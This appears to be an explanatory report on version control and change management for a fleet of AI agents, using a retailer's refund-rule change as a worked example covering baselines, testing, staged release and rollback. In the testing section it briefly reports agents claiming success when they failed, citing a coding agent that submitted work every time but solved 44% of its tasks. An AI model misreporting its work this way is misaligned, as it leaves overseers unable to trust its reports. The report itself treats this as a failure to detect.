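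*Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes how one developer used coding agents to build a 108,000-line program over 283 sessions. The agents worked from 54 files of instructions and specifications, and the main failure was that specifications went stale. In one case, an agent connected damage calculations to data fields that the project had already replaced. A drift detector now runs at the start of each session and warns the agent if code has changed without its specification. Vasilopoulos doesn't report how many stale files it has caught. Maintaining the files took one to two hours a week, or about one to two minutes per file.

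This shortage of field evidence is common in research on software engineering for agents. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 355 papers for *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* and found many controlled evaluations but less evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation.

### The control record and the baseline

The retailer begins by writing the refund rule once and giving it a control record.

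| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item and revision | REFUND-WINDOW, revision 7 |
| Text | Customers can return purchases made on or after 1 March 2027 within 14 days, and earlier purchases within 30 days. |
| Digest | A short code that software computes from the text, and that changes if anyone alters the text |
| State | Approved |
| Owner | Head of customer policy |
| Approver | Legal director |
| Reason | Board decision of 12 January 2027 to reduce late returns |
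| Kind | Company rule, which overrides any other copy |
| Linked items | Prompts, tests, tool descriptions and web pages that depend on the rule |
| Next change | 31 March 2027, when nobody can use the 30-day clause any more |

ACM's basic record holds an item's number, text, digest, state and origin, and allows custom fields. The retailer would use these fields for the owner, the reason and the date of the next change. An agent uses the "kind" entry to decide which source to follow when two disagree. An item's state can only move forward, from draft through validated, approved, released and deprecated to archived.

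The text itself needs to be stored centrally. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns news into podcasts and loads every agent's prompt from a separate repository at run time. Policy staff can edit a prompt there without changing the program's code, and operators can keep agents on a chosen version or restore an earlier one. But these edits bypass the checks in the normal software release, so the repository needs its own.

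A baseline then records the rule together with everything tested with it. The retailer has 140 agents that answer customers' questions, 50 that also pay refunds and 10 that draft emails and help pages, so it needs three baselines. The one for refund agents might list a particular version of the model, revision 18 of the system prompt, revision 7 of the refund rule, revision 3 of the refund tool's description and the test set that this combination passed. ACM requires exact revisions in a baseline. An entry such as "latest prompt" would no longer identify the tested prompt once someone edited it.

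The retailer could buy part of this system. Quessada-Vial compared five commercial platforms and found that all of them keep versions of prompts, but none provides a fixed baseline of the whole system or a model of its dependencies.

### Tracing the old rule

It is easy to change the rule in the central store, but harder to find the prompts, tests, web pages and memory notes that repeat the old version.

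Links between records help with part of this. The refund rule might feed a returns procedure, which feeds an email template that prints a deadline. A search that stops after one step would find the procedure but miss the template. Quessada-Vial demonstrated this on a system of 13 items, where a one-step search found six of the nine affected items and a full trace found all nine. The system was built to contain indirect links, so the result doesn't show how often a one-step search fails in practice.

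No trace can follow a link that nobody recorded. If a team wrote "customers have a month to change their minds" in a prompt two years ago, the retailer has to search the text itself. Two different searches give a rough idea of how many copies remain. Suppose a keyword search finds 40 copies, a language model reading every file finds 45, and 36 appear in both lists. If the searches miss copies independently, the estimated total is

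40 × 45 / 36 = 50

Together they found 49, so by this estimate about one copy remains. The true number is probably higher, because both searches are likely to miss an oddly worded copy.

Each kind of copy needs its own correction. Prompts should load the central text instead of paraphrasing it. Test cases need updated expected answers. The web team has to correct the help pages that agents retrieve. Memory is the least certain case, since Quessada-Vial leaves long-term memory management outside ACM. The simplest policy is to stop agents from saving company rules in memory and to delete any notes about refunds they have already saved.

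As a last check, software can ask each of the 200 agents how long a customer has to return a purchase made on 2 March. Any agent that answers "30 days" has a copy that the searches missed.

The next time a policy page changes, a drift detector like the one Vasilopoulos built could raise an alarm if the prompts that depend on that page have not changed too. It would need a list of which prompts depend on which pages. The alarm should go to the rule's owner as well as the agent, because the agent may lack the authority to correct the prompt.

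### Grading the change by risk

More dangerous changes deserve more checking. Narayanan and Nagaraj offer a score for each agent:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the harm a wrong output could do, from 1 to 10. A is the agent's autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is the sum of the scores for the agent's tools, capped at 20, where a tool that only reads internal data scores 0.5 and one that acts irreversibly scores 5. A score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in the top tier, and a score below 15.2 puts it in the lowest.

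Suppose the retailer has an agent that only answers questions, using two tools that read internal data. With an impact of 3 and an autonomy of 5, it scores 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 1 = 9.4, which puts it in the lowest tier. A refund agent with an impact of 6, the same autonomy and the same two tools, plus one that makes irreversible payments, scores 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 6 = 20.4, which puts it in the middle tier. The higher tier makes sense because a wrong payment is usually harder to correct than a wrong answer.

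However, the score rates one agent at a time, and the retailer is changing one rule for all 200. If the 50 refund agents each handle 40 requests a day, and 10% of those requests arrive between day 15 and day 30, agents using the old rule would approve 200 refunds a day that the company no longer owes. At $40 each, that is $8,000 a day. The retailer should therefore grade the change by its possible effect across the whole fleet, and use the agents' scores to decide which to test most thoroughly.

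### Testing the new rule

The number of tests depends on how rare a fault the retailer wants to catch. If a fault occurs in a share p of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of cases,

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

so about 300 tests are enough. Fifty tests would reveal such a fault only about 39% of the time.

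Even 300 clean results leave room for many mistakes in a large fleet. If the 190 agents that deal with customers hold 7,600 refund conversations a day, a fault in 1% of them affects 76 customers daily. A fault in 0.1% would still affect about eight, and detecting it with the same confidence takes about 3,000 tests. For payments, putting the limit in the refund tool is safer, because the tool can calculate the deadline from the date of purchase and refuse a late refund whatever the agent decides. An agent could still promise a refund that the tool then refuses, so the retailer still has to test what the agents tell customers.

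The cases should focus on purchases where the two rules give different answers or agents are likely to miscount. These include a purchase made on 28 February and returned on day 20, one made on 1 March and returned on day 14 or 15, and one made before midnight in one time zone and after it in another.

A stale copy will also have no visible effect on payments at first. The earliest purchase under the new rule can be returned until 15 March, so an agent that still applies 30 days cannot approve a late return before 16 March. Two weeks of normal payments after the change would therefore not show that the agents are using the new rule. The retailer has to run its tests with the date set to late March and check real refunds closely again from 16 March.

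Testers also need to check what happened in the refund system, since an agent may report success when it has failed. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes 1,750 runs of coding agents in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks. Jarmak also distinguishes between how often an agent succeeds at least once and how often it succeeds every time, both of which the same repeated trials can measure. An agent that handles a case correctly 90% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but will succeed in all five only 59% of the time. The second figure matters for refunds because each customer gets only one attempt.

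### Staged release and sessions in progress

Releasing a change to a few agents before the rest causes a problem when the change is to company policy. If ten agents had the 14-day rule on 1 March and the other 190 still had the 30-day rule, most customers would get the wrong answer.

Revision 7 avoids this because it gives both periods and the date that separates them. It is correct in both February and March, so the retailer can release it to ten agents in early February, then to 50, and then to all 200 well before the change. Every agent's behaviour then changes on the same day, provided its software supplies the current date and the date of purchase. If the board postpones the change, the owner has to issue a new revision before 1 March.

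The agents must also be able to load only approved texts. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can reject a change without stopping it, from an effective gate, which prevents a rejected change from running. The retailer's central store should therefore release only texts with an approval on file. Narayanan and Nagaraj add a run-time check that compares the digest of the prompt in use with the registered one and suspends the agent if they differ. This could have stopped the unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 from running, unless the person who made the edit could also change the register. Where software assembles a prompt from parts, the check would have to cover each part separately, because the whole text may differ on every run.

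Some agents will be in the middle of a conversation when a new version arrives. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Research, in which a lead agent delegates long searches to other agents. Ge and colleagues describe how the company ran the old and new versions together and gradually moved traffic to the new one, so that work in progress could finish.

That suits an improvement to a search method, where the old version is still acceptable, but not a correction to a rule that has become wrong. For such corrections, the retailer could end every session after 24 hours and have the refund tool reject requests from agents on a withdrawn baseline. A stopped agent can pass its conversation to an updated one, with an instruction to check any promise already made to the customer.

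### Retirement, logs and rollback

The old rule has to be removed in two steps. Before 1 March, staff remove every copy that states the 30-day period without a date. The 30-day clause in revision 7 must stay until 30 March, the last day a customer can return a purchase made on 28 February. On 31 March the owner issues revision 8, which gives only the 14-day period, and revision 7 goes to an archive that agents can't search. Without the "next change" entry in the control record, the expired clause would probably stay in the prompt for years.

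For each run, Narayanan and Nagaraj would log the agent's identity, the time, a code identifying the input, the agent's written reasoning, its actions, the tools it used with their results, and its output. They suggest keeping the log as long as the institution's other model records, typically seven years. Their list omits the prompt version, which the retailer would need most in a dispute. The baseline number would add only a few characters to each entry, and the archive can store the full text once for all the runs that used it.

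Suppose a customer complains in June that an agent promised 30 days for a purchase made in April. If the log shows a baseline from before February, the agent had a stale rule, and staff can find everyone else who dealt with an agent on that baseline. If the log shows the current baseline, more likely the model made a mistake or read an old copy of the rule in a web page or memory note. The tool results in the log would help staff work out which happened.

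The retailer also needs to prepare for rollbacks. If it also changed the system prompt in March and the agents became rude, restoring the whole January baseline would bring back the 30-day rule. Before each release, the retailer should build and test a fallback that combines the earlier prompt with the current company rules. Because ACM's states are one-way, staff would have to reissue an archived text under a new revision number to make it active again, which gives someone a reason to check it against current policy.

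Rollback also doesn't undo what agents have already done. The retailer would still have to use its logs to find customers who received a wrong answer or refund, and decide whether to honour the mistake.

### A new model with the same text

Changing the model can alter the fleet's behaviour without any edit to its instructions. Revision 7 doesn't specify whether the 14 days run from the order or from delivery, so one model might count from the order and its successor from delivery. Comparing versions of the instructions wouldn't reveal the difference.

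Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent as soon as its model version changed and reinstate it only after it passed its tests again, with no exceptions in the top two tiers. That is reasonable for a bank's trading agent, but it could stop all 200 of the retailer's agents on the day a supplier releases an update. The retailer would do better to test the new model beside the old one and switch afterwards, as long as the supplier keeps the old one available. It would then need to suspend agents only if the supplier switched models without warning.

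They would check for a new version hourly in the top tier, daily in the middle tier and weekly in the lowest. A weekly check would find a change after 3.5 days on average. The retailer's 140 question-answering agents are in the lowest tier, and at 40 conversations a day each, they would hold 19,600 conversations in that time. Since one automatic query can cover every agent on the same model, the retailer has little reason to check any of them less often than daily. It could also run 30 of its test cases each night to catch changes in behaviour that come without a new version name.

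### Approving daily edits

Teams that edit prompts every day may object that approval is too slow. Neumann and colleagues note that developers rarely report systematic tests of their system prompts, so for many teams this would also be a new step.

The objection has some force, because agents keep using the faulty text while its correction waits for approval. Suppose review catches a serious mistake in a share p of edits, and each mistake would otherwise last L days. If a day with the mistake does as much harm as a day with the old fault, review is worthwhile only if it takes less than p × L days. If one edit in ten contains a mistake that would last four days, the limit is 0.4 days, or about ten hours, so an approval that takes a week would do more harm than good.

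Mushkani estimates the average time to fix a harmful output at 30.5 hours with an open store, 11.8 hours with reviewed prompts and 5.6 hours when groups can also block a prompt. These estimates come from an invented log of incidents and depend on assumptions about how people would respond, so they can't settle whether control makes corrections faster.

Medical device regulators take a more useful approach and approve a class of changes in advance. Manufacturers generally have to apply to the FDA again when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. Because that would be slow for AI software that a company wants to keep improving, the agency lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application.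 The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

In the 2024 text that Innolitics reproduces, a plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their effects. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that once the FDA has authorised a device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. The FDA therefore judges the method as well as the intended result before the changes are made.

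The retailer could write a similar plan for simple facts such as opening hours, phone numbers and delivery charges. The plan would list the fields that may change, the limits for each and what could go wrong, and it would require the automatic tests. The owner of each fact could then edit it alone, as long as the plan covers the change. If each of 300 tests takes 30 seconds and 20 run at once, the tests finish in seven and a half minutes.

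| Change | Example | Who approves it | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by a plan | New opening hours | The fact's owner | Automatic tests |
| Ordinary | The 14-day refund rule | The rule's owner and someone outside the team | 300 or more cases, staged release |
| Major | A new model or payment tool | The same people and a senior manager | All tests, old and new versions side by side |
| Emergency | Return to the tested fallback | The person on call | A short test at once, full review the next working day |

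Changing only the number in the refund rule might have fitted such a plan. But Revision 7 also adds a clause about earlier purchases, so it needs ordinary approval. The retailer has seven weeks between the board's decision and the effective date to get it.

Software can stop people from passing off a large change as a small one by comparing the old and new texts and sending any edit outside the named fields to full review. It can't measure the combined effect of many permitted edits, so the retailer should also rerun its full set of tests every month.

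### Which practices carry over

Most of document control is useful for a fleet of agents, though many practices need a different mechanism.

| Practice | Verdict | What happens with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Revision numbers and effective dates | Transfers | Software can check the version on every run |
| Approval by someone outside the author's team | Transfers | The central store refuses unapproved text |
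| Keeping old versions | Transfers | The archive must be out of the agents' reach |
| Master list of documents | Transfers with changes | It must also cover models, tool descriptions and memory |
| Tracing the effects of a change | Transfers with changes | Staff must also search for copies that nobody listed |
| Periodic review | Transfers with changes | Reviews must be far more frequent |
| Withdrawing old copies | Transfers with changes | Memory notes and open sessions count as copies |
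| Fault reports from users of the procedure | Transfers with changes | Agents need an instruction to report, and a person must read the reports |
| Training sign-off | Fails | Testing takes its place |
| Each holder updating their own copy | Fails | Agents load the text from one store |
| No review for a replacement in kind | Fails for models | Every new model needs testing |

An employee's initials on a new procedure show that somebody explained it to them and that they accept responsibility for following it, but an agent's statement that it has read the refund rule shows neither. The agent may repeat the rule correctly and still miscount the days, so the retailer has to watch it handle cases.

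Testing has one advantage over training, which is that 140 identical agents can share one set of tests, while the retailer would need 140 employees to sign for a new rule individually. But once agents build up their own memories, they are no longer identical, and a result from one is weaker evidence about the others. This is another reason to keep company rules out of memory.

How often to review a prompt depends on how fast its text goes out of date, and nobody has measured this for customer-service prompts. If we assume a half-life of three months, the ageing formula implies that a prompt is out of date about 66% of the time under yearly review and 11% under monthly review. Reviewing the prompts of 200 agents by hand every month would be a lot of work. If the agents load shared facts from one store, reviewers can check each fact once a month and read the rest of a prompt only when its model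 changes or its logs show that agents have stopped following the prompt.
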